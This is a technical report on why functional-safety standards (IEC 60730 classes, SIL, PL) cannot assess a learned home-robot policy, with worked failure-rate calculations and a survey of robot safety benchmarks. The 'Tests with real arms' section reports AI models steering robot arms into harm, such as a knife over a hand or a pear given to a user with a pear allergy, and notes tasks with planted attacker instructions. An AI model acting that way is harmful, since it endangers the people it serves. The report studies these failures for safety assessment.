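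### Published equivalences

The correspondence between SIL and PL is well founded because both schemes use PFH. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 accepts subsystems with a SIL only if they are intended for frequent or continuous demands and their designers followed Route 1<sub>H</sub> of IEC 61508. Route 1<sub>H</sub> limits the SIL according to the hardware's fault tolerance and the share of its failures that are safe or detected. ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, notes that ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 still differ in how they validate software and determine the necessary risk reduction.

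Chip makers' comparisons with Classes A to C have a weaker basis. Microchip's *Functional Safety Standards and Levels* describes SIL 1 and Class A as the lowest degrees of hazard in their schemes, and SIL 4 and Class C as the highest. This ranks the grades within each scheme but doesn't provide a conversion between them. Matching the grades from the bottom up pairs Class C with SIL 3, but matching them from the top down pairs it with SIL 4.

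Equating Class A with SIL 1 is also misleading, because a SIL 1 function has to reduce a risk, whereas nobody relies on a Class A function for safety. Intertek explains Classes B and C in terms of hazards and fault tolerance, without assigning a SIL or PL to either class.

A gas burner control is Class C because its failure could cause an explosion, even if it almost never fails. However, Microchip's *IEC 60730 Class B and C Safety Standards* describes Class C functions as having a "higher risk of failure", which makes the class sound like a failure rate.

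### Standards that use both schemes

Power tools have both kinds of requirement. The current IEC 62841-1, *Electric motor-operated hand-held tools, transportable tools and lawn and garden machinery* (2025), includes a table of required performance levels and an annex on applying ISO 13849-1 to power tools. It also cites IEC 60730-1.

CENELEC's draft amendment *Electric motor-operated hand-held tools, transportable tools and lawn and garden machinery* (2026) combines software classes with PLs. The safety function has a PL, and its software must meet the Class B requirements of IEC 60730-1:2022 if a failure of the programmable circuit would disable the function. One subclause of those requirements applies only at PL c and above, so the draft uses Class B software at more than one PL. This is a good reason not to equate Class B with any single PL.

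The draft would also allow microcontrollers in Category 1 if their software meets these requirements, but this is a special arrangement for power tools. Category 1 requires well-tried components, and DGUV points out that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 explicitly excludes complex ones. If a robot maker reused a Category 1 controller from a hedge trimmer, a machinery assessor could reject the category.

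CENELEC's draft amendment would allow a single channel with periodic self-tests to run its test each time someone operates the power switch, or at least every five minutes. That may suit a drill that someone switches on for each hole, but not the guard of a home robot that runs all day. The enquiry on the draft closed in April 2026, but CENELEC has not yet published the amendment.

Robotic lawnmowers are closer to the home robot, since they move by themselves near children and pets. Their standard, IEC 60335-2-107, began as a part 2 of the appliance standard, but IEC intends the power-tool standard, IEC 62841-1, to replace the fifth edition of IEC 60335-1 for lawn and garden machinery. A mower maker therefore has to check which general standard applies to its edition of the mower standard before choosing between Table R.1 and a performance level. Resembling a mower doesn't bring a household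 robot under the power-tool standard, but the change shows that a committee can add performance levels to products that used to follow the appliance rules.

According to nlfnorm.cz, a Czech information service on product rules, the ISO 13577 series for industrial furnaces accepts IEC 61508, IEC 61511 (for the process industry), IEC 62061 or ISO 13849-1, as applicable. Each function has a required SIL or PL. The series does not allow ISO 13849-1's shortcut for estimating a PL without MTTF<sub>D</sub> data.

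### A worked conversion

Suppose the robot's guard has a single channel with an MTTF<sub>D</sub> of 50 years and 90% diagnostic coverage. A year has 8,760 hours, so its dangerous failure rate is

$$\lambda_D = \frac{1}{50 \times 8{,}760} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{-6} \text{ per hour}$$

The tests miss 10% of these failures:

$$\lambda_{DU} = (1 - 0.9) \times 2.28 \times 10^{-6} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}$$

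This is within the band for PL d and SIL 2. The bar chart in ISO 13849-1 for estimating the PL also gives PL d in Category 2, because 50 years is a high MTTF<sub>D</sub> and 90% is medium coverage.

Without the tests, the failure rate would still be in the band for PL c. But the guard would not qualify for PL c, because Category B allows at most PL b and Category 1 excludes the microcontroller.

The figure of $2.3 \times 10^{-7}$ is optimistic because it assumes that the tests never fail. Suppose the test circuit also has an MTTF<sub>D</sub> of 50 years and nobody notices when it breaks. Over the 20-year life that ISO 13849-1 assumes, it will be out of action for an average of

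$$1 - \frac{50}{20}\left(1 - e^{-20/50}\right) \approx 18\%$$

of the time. During that time, the guard also misses the failures it would normally detect, which adds

$$0.18 \times 0.9 \times 2.28 \times 10^{-6} \approx 3.6 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}$$

The total is about $5.9 \times 10^{-7}$, more than twice the first estimate but still within the range for PL d. ISO 13849-1 requires the MTTF<sub>D</sub> of a Category 2 test channel to be more than half that of the channel it checks. With an MTTF<sub>D</sub> at that limit, 25 years, the total would be about $8.7 \times 10^{-7}$, not far below the upper limit for PL d.

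Other methods will give somewhat different results. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report on calculating PFH with Markov models, attributes the differences to modelling approaches and unavoidable simplifications. Markov models follow a system as its parts fail. If a guard is close to the edge of a band, the designer should use better parts instead of looking for a more favourable method.

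### What the Class B report leaves unproved

The example assumed the 50 years and the 90%. A Class B report usually doesn't establish either, and a PL d claim needs other evidence as well:

| Needed for PL d in Category 2 | What Class B evidence can contribute | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Channel MTTF<sub>D</sub> | A list of how each part can fail | How often each part fails |
| Diagnostic coverage | An accepted measure for each listed fault | The share of dangerous failures the measures detect |
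| Frequent enough tests | The test interval and response time | How often the robot needs the guard |
| Common-cause protection | Results of fault and disturbance tests | At least 65 points on the checklist |
| Suitable software | Development and test records | A comparison with ISO 13849-1's measures for PL d |
| The required level | The hazard and the function's class | A risk assessment that shows PL d is enough |

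Some of the Class B work carries over to ISO 13849-1. For programmable logic with more than 60% diagnostic coverage, that standard calls for at least one test measure each for the working memory, the program memory and the processor. A Class B control normally has all of these. But each measure must have a coverage of at least 60%. According to DGUV, the designer must generally base coverage figures on a failure analysis of the actual application.

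In Category 2, the control must test itself at least 100 times as often as the safety function is needed, unless it tests itself at the moment of demand and still prevents the harm. If the learned policy makes the guard stop the arm once every ten minutes, the guard needs a complete test every six seconds. A full memory test that takes ten seconds would be too slow. With the five-minute interval from CENELEC's draft, the guard would meet the requirement only if it were needed no more than about once every eight hours. Hauke and colleagues say that testing only 25 times as often as the demand increases the probability of failure by up to about 10%. A slightly slow test is therefore a smaller problem than an unknown demand rate, and nobody may know the rate until the robot has worked in real homes.

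### When the evidence can be reused

A designer can reasonably reuse a SIL 2 motor controller in a function that needs PL d if the controller's certificate covers the same stopping function and the robot stays within the conditions of use. The designer adds the controller's PFH to those of the other subsystems. If the controller has a PFH of $5 \times 10^{-8}$ and the guard, including its sensor, has $5.9 \times 10^{-7}$, the total is $6.4 \times 10^{-7}$. The conditions matter because the manufacturer may have calculated the PFH assuming that the buyer adds external tests. The designer can't use that figure for a robot without those tests.

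Using the SIL 2 controller in an appliance assessment takes more work, because the assessor still has to check the faults in Table R.1 or R.2, even if the controller's failure rate is very low. A robot maker should therefore ask the supplier for the failure analysis and a description of the self-tests, as well as the certificate. Development records are easier to reuse, since IEC based many of its software techniques for appliances on IEC 61508-3.

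Failure rates don't always transfer between products, even for the same part. Designers describe a relay's wear by its B<sub>10D</sub>, the number of operations after which 10% of the relays have failed dangerously. With $n$ operations a year,

$$\text{MTTF}_D = \frac{B_{10D}}{0.1 \times n}$$

A relay with a B<sub>10D</sub> of one million has an MTTF<sub>D</sub> of about 3,300 years in a washing machine that operates it 3,000 times a year. If the robot's guard switches the relay about twice a minute, that is roughly a million operations a year, and the MTTF<sub>D</sub> falls to 10 years. The designer would also have to replace the relay every year, because 10% of such relays would have failed by then.

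Passing a Class B assessment doesn't by itself justify labelling a control "SIL 2" or "PL d". An engineer can work out the PL by adding the missing failure rates to the maker's circuit diagram, failure analysis and test results, but will have to start with the circuit if the maker has only the Class B certificate.

None of these calculations gives the learned policy a PL. According to DGUV, the software section of ISO 13849-1:2023 has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. The guard's PFH covers only failures of the guard, so an accident like the one with the soup does not increase it.

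## Putting a learned policy through the assessment

Someone asks the home robot to put a pan of soup on the hob. The front ring is already hot, and a tea towel is lying across it. The robot's learned policy commands the arm to lower the pan onto the towel and open the gripper, and the towel may catch fire.

An assessor could apply the same checks to this policy as to a washing machine's temperature limit. Suppose the large processor that runs the policy has every self-test a Class C function needs, and the manufacturer has added a second processor that runs the same policy for comparison. This assumption is generous, because a chip maker's self-test library may not cover such a large processor at all.

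### The checks, row by row

While the pan comes down, the checks give these results:

| Row | What the check compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | The pattern read back with the pattern written | Pass |
| Program counter | The steps completed with the steps expected | Pass |
| Clock | The timer's count with a second oscillator | Pass |
| Working memory | The pattern read back with the pattern written | Pass |
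| Weights | Their checksum now with their checksum in the factory | Pass |
| Watchdog | The time of each refresh with the permitted window | Pass |
| Communication | Each command's checksum and sequence number with the expected ones | Pass |
| Camera input | The image's age and brightness with permitted ranges | Pass |
| Arm output | The joints' positions with the commanded positions | Pass |
| Channel comparison | The command with the second processor's command | Pass |

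All of these results are correct. The memory works, the weights are the ones the manufacturer released, and the arm is following the policy's commands exactly.

If $u_t$ is the command that reaches the motors, the checks give good evidence that

$$u_t = \pi_\theta(o_t, g)$$

which means that the robot is carrying out what its policy computed from the image and the instruction. Safety requires something else:

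$$u_t \in S(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual state of the kitchen, including the towel and the hot ring, and $S(x_t)$ is the set of commands that would hurt nobody in it. As the pan comes down, the first statement is true and the second is false. The reverse can happen if a corrupted weight makes the arm stop short of the hob, since the checksum fails but nobody gets hurt.

An assessor learns more from the same checks on a washer-dryer, because its program stores the safety limit as a number, 95 °C. If the temperature reading and the stored limit are correct and the processor compares them correctly, the heater will turn off when it should. The policy has no stored limit for towels, so confirming that its memory is intact gives the assessor much less evidence that it will handle them safely.

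The plausibility check comes closest to examining the situation. A manufacturer could add one that rejects any command to put a pan on a cloth, but it would need to recognise the cloth and detect whether the ring is hot. That would make it a new protective function with its own sensors, software class and errors, and someone would have to foresee the hazard from cloths before building it.

### The class of the policy

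The policy's class depends on what else would prevent the fire. Suppose the robot has a heat camera with its own processor, which stops the arm from lowering anything onto a hot ring unless the ring is clear. If this function provides all the necessary protection, nobody relies on the policy to prevent the fire, so the policy is Class A for this hazard and the assessor evaluates the heat camera instead.

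This result is reasonable, but the manufacturer has to repeat the argument for every hazard. The guard's force limit protects people's hands, but a pan set down gently on a towel can start a fire without triggering it. A manufacturer who classifies the whole policy as Class A because the robot has a Class C force limit has no protection against that fire.

Without a heat camera, the policy's mistake alone is enough to cause the fire, which points to Class C by the reasoning of the 2007 interpretation sheet. The manufacturer must then provide the stronger tests and a stricter structure. These make a broken processor more likely to be detected, but the robot described in the table put the pan on the towel even though it already had them.

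In an intermediate case, the manufacturer may need both the policy and another function, such as a heat sensor that detects thick towels but not thin ones. The policy would be Class B by the same reasoning. The assessor would check it against a shorter list of faults, which also omits bad choices of action.

If something other than the policy prevents a fire, the assessor doesn't evaluate the policy. Otherwise, the assessor evaluates how the processor executes the policy, but not whether the policy chooses safe actions.

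A manufacturer might try to avoid the expense of Class C by classifying the policy as Class A and telling owners in the robot's manual not to rely on it for safety. But if nothing else keeps the pan off the towel, owners are relying on the policy despite that warning. An assessor should accept Class A only if the manufacturer can name another function that provides the protection.

A better argument for leaving the policy out is that the 2007 sheet covers software in protective electronic circuits, and the policy is meant to move pans, not to prevent fires. Read strictly, the sheet may not require Class B or C for the policy. The software would then go unevaluated in the case where nothing else protects the household.

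### Comparing two policies

The channel comparison passed because both processors ran the same policy on the same image. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes generative policies, which learn a range of possible actions and sample from it, so two working copies may command different movements even from the same image. If the designer gives both copies the same random numbers, they should agree apart from small rounding differences. The comparison is then a good way to detect a broken processor, but a mistake in the policy will appear in both copies. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) warns of this danger in identical models and proposes a vote among models with different designs or training.

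Two different policies can also disagree when neither is wrong. Suppose a mug stands between the gripper and the hob, and the arm can pass it equally well on the left or the right. If each policy chooses a side at random, they will disagree half the time, and a comparison that cuts the drive power at every disagreement would stop the robot just as often. Averaging the commands would be worse, because the average of 10 centimetres to the left and 10 centimetres to the right would send the arm straight into the mug.

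*Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) demonstrates the problem using a simple navigation task in which the path could go either way round a circle. The policies agreed along each familiar path and disagreed in unfamiliar areas, as a designer would want. But the policies also disagreed where the two paths split, although both directions were correct.

Lee and colleagues then compared a group of five policies with a method that needs only one, which measures how badly the chosen action fits the policy's training objective. The policies they tested succeeded about half the time, and each task had 100 trials. In the simulated tasks with cameras, the single-policy method's F1 score, which counts both missed failures and false alarms, was 42.7% higher on average. The single-policy method avoids the false alarm at the mug. However, it measures whether an action resembles the policy's training,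 and putting a pan on a hob may resemble it very well, with or without the towel.

The manufacturer could instead train both policies to always pass on the left. The drawback, as *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) points out, is that a new obstacle may rule out one way of doing a task while another still works. For example, a robot that has learned to use only the front ring can't avoid the towel by using the back one.

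Disagreement among policies is still a useful sign that the robot is somewhere unfamiliar. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) uses a group of policies this way because their predictions should vary little in familiar scenes and a lot in new ones. *SAFE-CHEM* (2026) applies a similar method to a chemistry robot. But a towel in a kitchen may not be unfamiliar enough to make the policies disagree.

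The more serious danger is that both policies choose the towel. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a similar problem with ordinary software. In one experiment, 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same program without communicating. Twenty-four of the versions sometimes failed, and they failed together significantly more often than they would have by chance if the failures were independent. One possible cause of shared failures is a gap in the specification that everyone fills in the same way. The instruction "Put the pan on the hob" has a gap like this, since it doesn't mention towels.

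Trained models can share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer, and that the errors of more accurate models were more strongly correlated. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), combining several models in one study improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models got six of 46 questions wrong, though this sample is too small to prove much. These studies tested language models, but robot developers also share training data and pretrained networks, so it would be risky to assume that their policies make independent mistakes.

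Suppose each of two policies would put the pan on the towel in 1 of 100 such scenes. If their errors are independent, both will do it in only 1 scene in 10,000. If half of the first policy's errors also occur in the second, both will do it in 1 scene in 200, and the comparison will miss half of the first policy's errors. The manufacturer would have to measure this overlap before claiming any benefit from a second policy.

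### Looking for a specification, a module and coverage

Self-tests were never supposed to find systematic faults, so the assessor should also try the development stages, for which IEC lists techniques in Annex H. Each stage has some equivalent in a trained network:

| Stage | Closest equivalent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Demonstrations and the training objective | A rule about hot rings and towels |
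| Architecture | A diagram of the layers, inputs and timing | Any difference between a safe policy and a dangerous one |
| Module design | One layer of the network | A job that someone can state in terms of the kitchen |
| Coding | The programs that train and run the network | Rules for the values of the weights |
| Module test | Known numbers sent through one layer | Anything beyond the arithmetic |
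| Integration test | The policy running with real cameras and motors | A check of the chosen action |
| Validation | Trials in real or simulated kitchens | An agreed list of kitchens and safe results |

**Specification.** The washer-dryer's decision table needed three rows. If twenty yes-or-no facts about a hob affect where the pan may go, such as whether each ring is hot and whether a child is within reach, a complete table needs

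$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

rows. Someone would also have to know which twenty facts matter. Demonstrations avoid this work, but they are a poor substitute for a specification. A policy can depart from them harmlessly by taking a shorter path, or copy them dangerously. If an operator once put a pan on a towel on a cold ring, and the camera couldn't show that the ring was cold, the policy may have learned to do the same on a hot one.

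Because the washer-dryer's software is divided into modules, a programmer can correct the temperature limit without touching the door-lock code. Retraining the robot's policy with several hundred examples of towels on hobs, however, may change weights throughout the network. The robot might then avoid towels but handle cups differently. The appliance standard requires an analysis of what a modification affects. For a retrained policy, the safest assumption is that it affects everything, so the developers should repeat the whole validation.

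**Coverage** usually means how much of a program's code the tests have run. It is useful for a heater whose program has a branch that runs only above 95 °C, because a tool can show whether any test reached that branch. A neural network runs almost the same instructions for every image, so a single picture of an empty hob may cover all of its code.

Testing every input is also impossible. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lists two robot controllers that take square colour images 224 pixels wide. At one byte per pixel for each of three colours, an image has 150,528 bytes, and the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. Most of those images are noise, but nobody has a list of the ones that could come from a kitchen. The washer-dryer's limit module, by comparison, had 32,768 possible combinations of inputs and counter values.

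Some of the development rules still apply to a learned policy. The manufacturer can give each dataset, training program and set of weights a unique version number. It can also validate the exact weights it will install, which matters if it compresses them after training. An assessor should ask for all of this, because test results don't show that the robot is safe if the factory installs a different policy from the one tested.

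### Random faults in the policy's processor

The hardware checks are still worth having. A robot with a sound policy can spill soup if its processor miscalculates, and the size of the policy's neural network makes such faults harder to detect.

A policy with 7 billion weights at 2 bytes each needs 14 gigabytes of memory. OpenVLA, a policy that takes images and instructions, is about this size. If the memory can deliver 200 gigabytes per second, reading every weight once takes

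$$\frac{14}{200} = 0.07 \text{ seconds}$$

The checksum has to share the memory's bandwidth with the policy, which needs it to choose its next action. If the checksum gets only 10 gigabytes per second, a full pass takes 1.4 seconds, and an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 35 centimetres in that time. At the 54 microseconds per kilobyte that STMicroelectronics gives for its small microcontroller, the pass would take about 12 minutes.

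The weights also belong to two rows of the table, because they shouldn't change during use but the robot normally copies them into working memory, where cells can get stuck at one value. The March C- test would need to access each word ten times, which would take at least 0.7 seconds if nothing else used the memory. Error-correcting memory is a better choice because it checks each word as the processor reads it.

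*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of random bit flips as a comparison for deliberate attacks. After 300 random flips, a version of OpenVLA with one-byte weights completed 80% of its simulated tasks, compared with 88% without flips. A real arm running another policy succeeded in 16 of 20 trials with random disturbances and 14 of 20 without. There were too few trials for either difference to show a clear effect.

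How much a flipped bit changes a weight depends on the number format. A flip in a one-byte weight changes the stored number by at most 128. In bfloat16, a common two-byte format, one flip can turn 0.5 into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. When Gao and colleagues used bfloat16, ten or more random flips produced results that weren't valid numbers. Such results stop the robot from working, but a simple check can detect them before the command reaches a motor.

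Random faults can be serious even with one-byte weights. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped about three bits in every 10,000 in a small language model, a far higher rate than in the OpenVLA test. Most of the 500 trials did little damage, but 26 made the model nearly useless. The paper traced some of these failures to a single bit.

Calculations can also go wrong when the memory is sound. Xie and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by adding random ones to the calculations of an AI agent in the video game Minecraft. The agent had a planner, which divided a task into steps, and a controller, which chose each movement. The planner's success rate fell sharply when about one bit in 50 million was wrong, while the controller's did not fall sharply until about one in 10,000 was. They explain that the controller runs often, so it can correct an error with its next movement, whereas one bad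 plan can misdirect many movements.

They also tried a remedy, a circuit that replaces any result outside the normal range with zero. At an error rate of one bit in 100,000, it raised the planner's success on one task from 0% to 85%, and added only 0.08% to the chip's area. Doing every calculation twice detects errors more directly, but requires at least twice as much computation.

These experiments probably simplify real faults. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the logic gates of a graphics processor for more than three million simulator hours. When a fault flipped bits in a result, it usually flipped more than one. This may matter less than it seems, since *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) found that a language model's average score fell only from 63.97 to 61.92 when a weight had two flipped bits instead of one.

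A bigger weakness for safety is that the robot and game experiments mostly count completed tasks. A robot can complete its task after swinging a hot pan past someone's face, or fail by stopping harmlessly in front of the hob. *DyQ-VLA* (2026) shows that the effect of an error can depend on when it happens. The same error in a robot's movement caused failure in one run, but the robot recovered in another run where the error came at a different step. An assessor can't work out from an average success rate what would happen if the error came while the pan was above a toddler.

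The manufacturer should therefore use error-correcting memory, check the weights, and reject impossible commands. These measures would make accidents from a broken processor rarer, but they wouldn't change what the policy does about the towel when the processor works.

### Whether the existing text already covers the case

A bad policy can fairly be called a systematic fault, like the washing machine's twenty-second delay, so nobody should blame the self-tests for missing the towel. Once someone has thought of the hazard, the manufacturer can write "never put anything on a cloth on a hot ring" as a requirement and test the robot against it. But following the development rules means checking software against its requirements, which can't reveal dangerous actions that nobody has thought to forbid. Fixing a dangerous action is also less certain, because the developers can't just change a number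 from 127 to 95.

Another objection is that the IEC never meant the classes to judge a robot's choices. That is a good defence of the classes, which do their own job well, and a laboratory that passes the policy's processor has not claimed that the robot will make good choices in a kitchen. However, the manufacturer still needs some way to get the robot approved, and the appliance standard may well apply. It covers battery-operated household appliances, and it excludes medical equipment and power tools but not home robots. A buyer who sees "Class C" on a data sheet may also think it describes the whole robot.

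The strongest objection comes from the introduction to IEC 60335-1:2020, under which an appliance can meet the written requirements and still fail the standard's safety principles because of "other features which impair the level of safety". A policy that puts pans on burning-hot towels could reasonably count as such a feature. The standard's scope also covers reasonably foreseeable hazards, such as a towel on a hob. So a laboratory doesn't have to approve the robot just because it passed every row of the table.

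This objection holds against anyone who treats a complete set of passes as proof of safety. It is less helpful to an assessor deciding what to test, because the provision applies only if someone examines and tests the appliance and finds the dangerous feature. The introduction suggests defining normal operation for appliances designed on new principles but doesn't supply the definition, which could sensibly mention cluttered hobs. A laboratory has good grounds to refuse approval if it lays a towel on the ring and sees the robot put the pan on it, but it may never discover this behaviour if it tests only with a clear hob.

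## How often correctly running policies act wrongly

Researchers have measured how well policies cope when a familiar scene changes, mostly in simulation, where the policy controls a virtual arm. Simulation suits this question because a virtual arm has no relays that can weld shut or sensors that can come loose, so its failures almost always come from the policy's choices or the simulator's physics.

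Most of these studies, like the bit-flip experiments, count only completed tasks, so a robot that drops a knife gets the same score of zero as one that drops a sponge.

### When the kitchen looks different

Robotics researchers often test policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for one arm. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Fei, Wang and colleagues at Fudan University and other institutions tested ten trained policies on altered versions of these tasks. They added or moved objects and varied the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the image quality.

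The set has 10,030 altered tasks, according to *DIVA* (2026), which ran each one once. Of these, 1,599 change the camera. With 1,599 trials and a success rate near 60%, chance usually shifts the measured rate by no more than about 2.4 percentage points, so it does not explain the large drops in the table.

The first four rows come from Fei and colleagues. The last comes from *ΔWAM* (2026), which tested its own policy on the same set. All figures are percentages of tasks completed.

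| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 70.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 91.2 | 86.8 | 58.4 |

The newest policy works well from an unusual starting pose, which all the older ones failed to handle. But it does hardly better than OpenVLA-OFT when the camera moves, and worse when the objects move. The best competing policy in the same comparison scored 14.9 points higher on camera changes, but still failed about one time in four. Camera changes matter for a wheeled robot because it sees the hob from a slightly different angle each time it parks.

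Fei and colleagues also found that adding extra objects to the table made little difference to several of the policies, but moving the object they were supposed to pick up sharply reduced their success. This suggests that the policies had partly learned where the object usually is instead of what it looks like. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes reported success rates above 90% largely to memorised movements.

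The instruction also had little effect on some policies. When Fei and colleagues left it blank, OpenVLA-OFT completed one group of tasks about as often as before. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the original object. The benchmark counts this as an ordinary failure, but in a kitchen the same error could mean handing someone a hot pan when they asked for the cold one.

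### Completing a task dangerously

Separating danger from failure requires recording what happens during a run, as Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) at the University of Notre Dame and the University of Pennsylvania did in *SafeVLA-Bench*. They left the tasks unchanged and checked each run against up to eight limits. For example, the robot must not press on anything with more than 200 newtons (roughly the weight of 20 kilograms), tilt an object more than 15 degrees while carrying it, or push any object outside the task more than 5 millimetres. They dropped a limit where the task requires breaking it, as when the robot has to tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

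Eighteen policies each made 800 runs on LIBERO. Fifteen of them completed more than 90% of their tasks but still broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of runs. Nine policies also made 900 runs each in RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchens, where 38% to 56% of the successful runs broke a limit.

Policies that completed more tasks were not necessarily safer. In one group of five kitchen policies, success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of runs that stayed within all the limits ranged only from 48.9% to 52.0%.

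Fan and colleagues pooled 18,000 of their runs and found that 58% of the failures broke a limit, compared with 22% of the successes. Combining these shares with the policies' success rates gives approximate numbers for each outcome:

| | Kept every limit | Broke at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 11,700 | 3,300 |
| Failed the task | 1,300 | 1,700 |

An assessor who looks only at failures would examine the 3,000 runs in the bottom row, 1,300 of which broke no limit. They would miss 3,300 runs in which the robot did its job but broke a limit.

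A policy can break a limit without injuring anyone. Pushing a salt shaker 6 millimetres breaks one, and the simulated scenes contain no people. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run of every policy broke a limit, so the limit may not suit the task. The simulator also smooths out very short impacts, which makes its forces unreliable. Moderate changes to the limits had little effect on how the policies ranked, but they do change the percentages. The results are therefore better for comparing policies than for predicting accidents.

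A small test on a real SO-101 arm found the same kind of problem. Four of the 26 successful runs (15%) were judged unsafe from video, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 34%.

The eight limits also leave out many household dangers. For example, a robot could stay within all of them while gently lowering a level pan onto a towel lying on a hot stove ring.

### Recognising a danger

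Avoiding the towel depends on knowing that cloth burns. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test this kind of knowledge. The first appeared in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). The second, described by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, has three parts:

- 319 written scenarios based on injury reports from American hospitals, with questions about what could go wrong
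- 287 computer-generated videos, some of which show an accident developing
- 164 images, each with a rule about what the robot can safely handle

Given four choices, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely injury in the written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. The top models scored lower, at 74%, when asked whether a proposed action would remove the risk, reduce it, increase it or leave it unchanged.

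They also did worse with images and videos. GPT-5's accuracy in recognising risks was 40% lower for videos than for text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27% lower. In the image test, a model might be told that its gripper can't hold an object whose weight is off-centre, and then asked to point to a safe place to grasp one. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of the answers broke the stated rule.

When asked to identify the last moment at which someone could have prevented the accident in a video, Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average. An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels about 19 centimetres in that time.

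These models are now more than a year old. In July 2026 Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's tasks and leaves the movements to a separate policy. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model improved significantly at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby, and that it could stop a humanoid robot when someone came close and resume work once the area was clear. However, its average error in finding a key moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, was still 0.96 seconds. If the coffee flows at 50 millilitres per second, that error amounts to 48 millilitres, or about a third of a small cup.

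Google tested its own model in each of these cases. It has also announced a third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). This is closer to what a home robot needs to do than answering multiple-choice questions. No robot moves in the 2025 benchmark, so a model could answer the question about the towel correctly while the policy that controls the arm still puts the pan on the towel.

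### Tests with real arms

In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose AI models direct control of a robot arm. The models received camera images and selected one action or short skill at a time. The researchers ran 92 simulated tasks three times each and 13 tasks once each on a real arm. They counted harm separately from success and included near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

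Some of the tasks contained planted instructions from an attacker. Without those tasks, the numbers of harmful runs were:

| Model | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25 of 240 (10%) | 2 of 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 of 240 (13%) | 2 of 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50 of 240 (21%) | 5 of 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 3 of 11 |

Eleven runs are too few to rank the models. Two other models, GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7, did much worse, but part of the harm came from unsteady control of the arm rather than bad decisions.

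The individual cases are more informative than the totals. GPT-6 Astra delivered a cup of milk to the right basket but carried it over a power strip. Gemini 4 Argon kept moving a knife above a hand that had just entered the target basket. Claude Opus 5.5 put a pear on a plate after the user had mentioned a pear allergy. In all three cases, the arm went where the model sent it, so the robot's self-tests would not have detected a fault.

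These percentages don't measure how often a home robot would cause harm, because Zhu and colleagues deliberately built danger into the tasks. Most household jobs don't involve a power strip under a cup of milk. But a home robot may do dozens of jobs a day for years.

The same study has clear examples of failing safely. With a person next to the real arm, none of the four models in the table managed to move a cleaver around a hand or pass someone a small knife without causing harm. In many of these runs, the model never started the required movement, which is inconvenient for someone who wants the knife but much better than a cut.

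*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports a larger test by Google DeepMind of its own policies. Its robotics team ran more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots, with eight versions of a policy and five basic tasks. The team changed the background, added soft toys as distractions, and replaced the object the robot had to pick up with an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar objects reduced success the most for the version that did best in familiar scenes.

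The team used these trials to check a different kind of simulator, a video model that generates what the robot's cameras would see after each movement. The model ranked the policies in roughly the right order, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

Such a simulator is useful for dangerous scenes because nobody has to stand next to a real knife. The team edited hazards into pictures of the robot's table, let the policies act in the generated video, and looked for unsafe behaviour. It then reproduced some of that behaviour on real robots. This is good evidence that the policies can choose dangerous actions, but not of how often they would do so in normal use, because the team was searching for bad examples.

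### What a home adds

The robots in both studies worked at tables that researchers had prepared. A trial in a home could come closer to measuring how often a policy acts dangerously in ordinary use, because the robot would encounter pets, visitors and clutter that changes every day, and dangers would arise at their usual rate.

If a developer reports that its robot cleared 95 of 100 tables, an assessor still doesn't know how dangerous the five failures were. The robot might have left a cup on the table each time, or dropped one on a child's foot. The developer could also truthfully report no accidents if a supervisor caught the robot's arm each time it reached for a hot pan. The assessor should ask how often someone intervened and what the robot was about to do.

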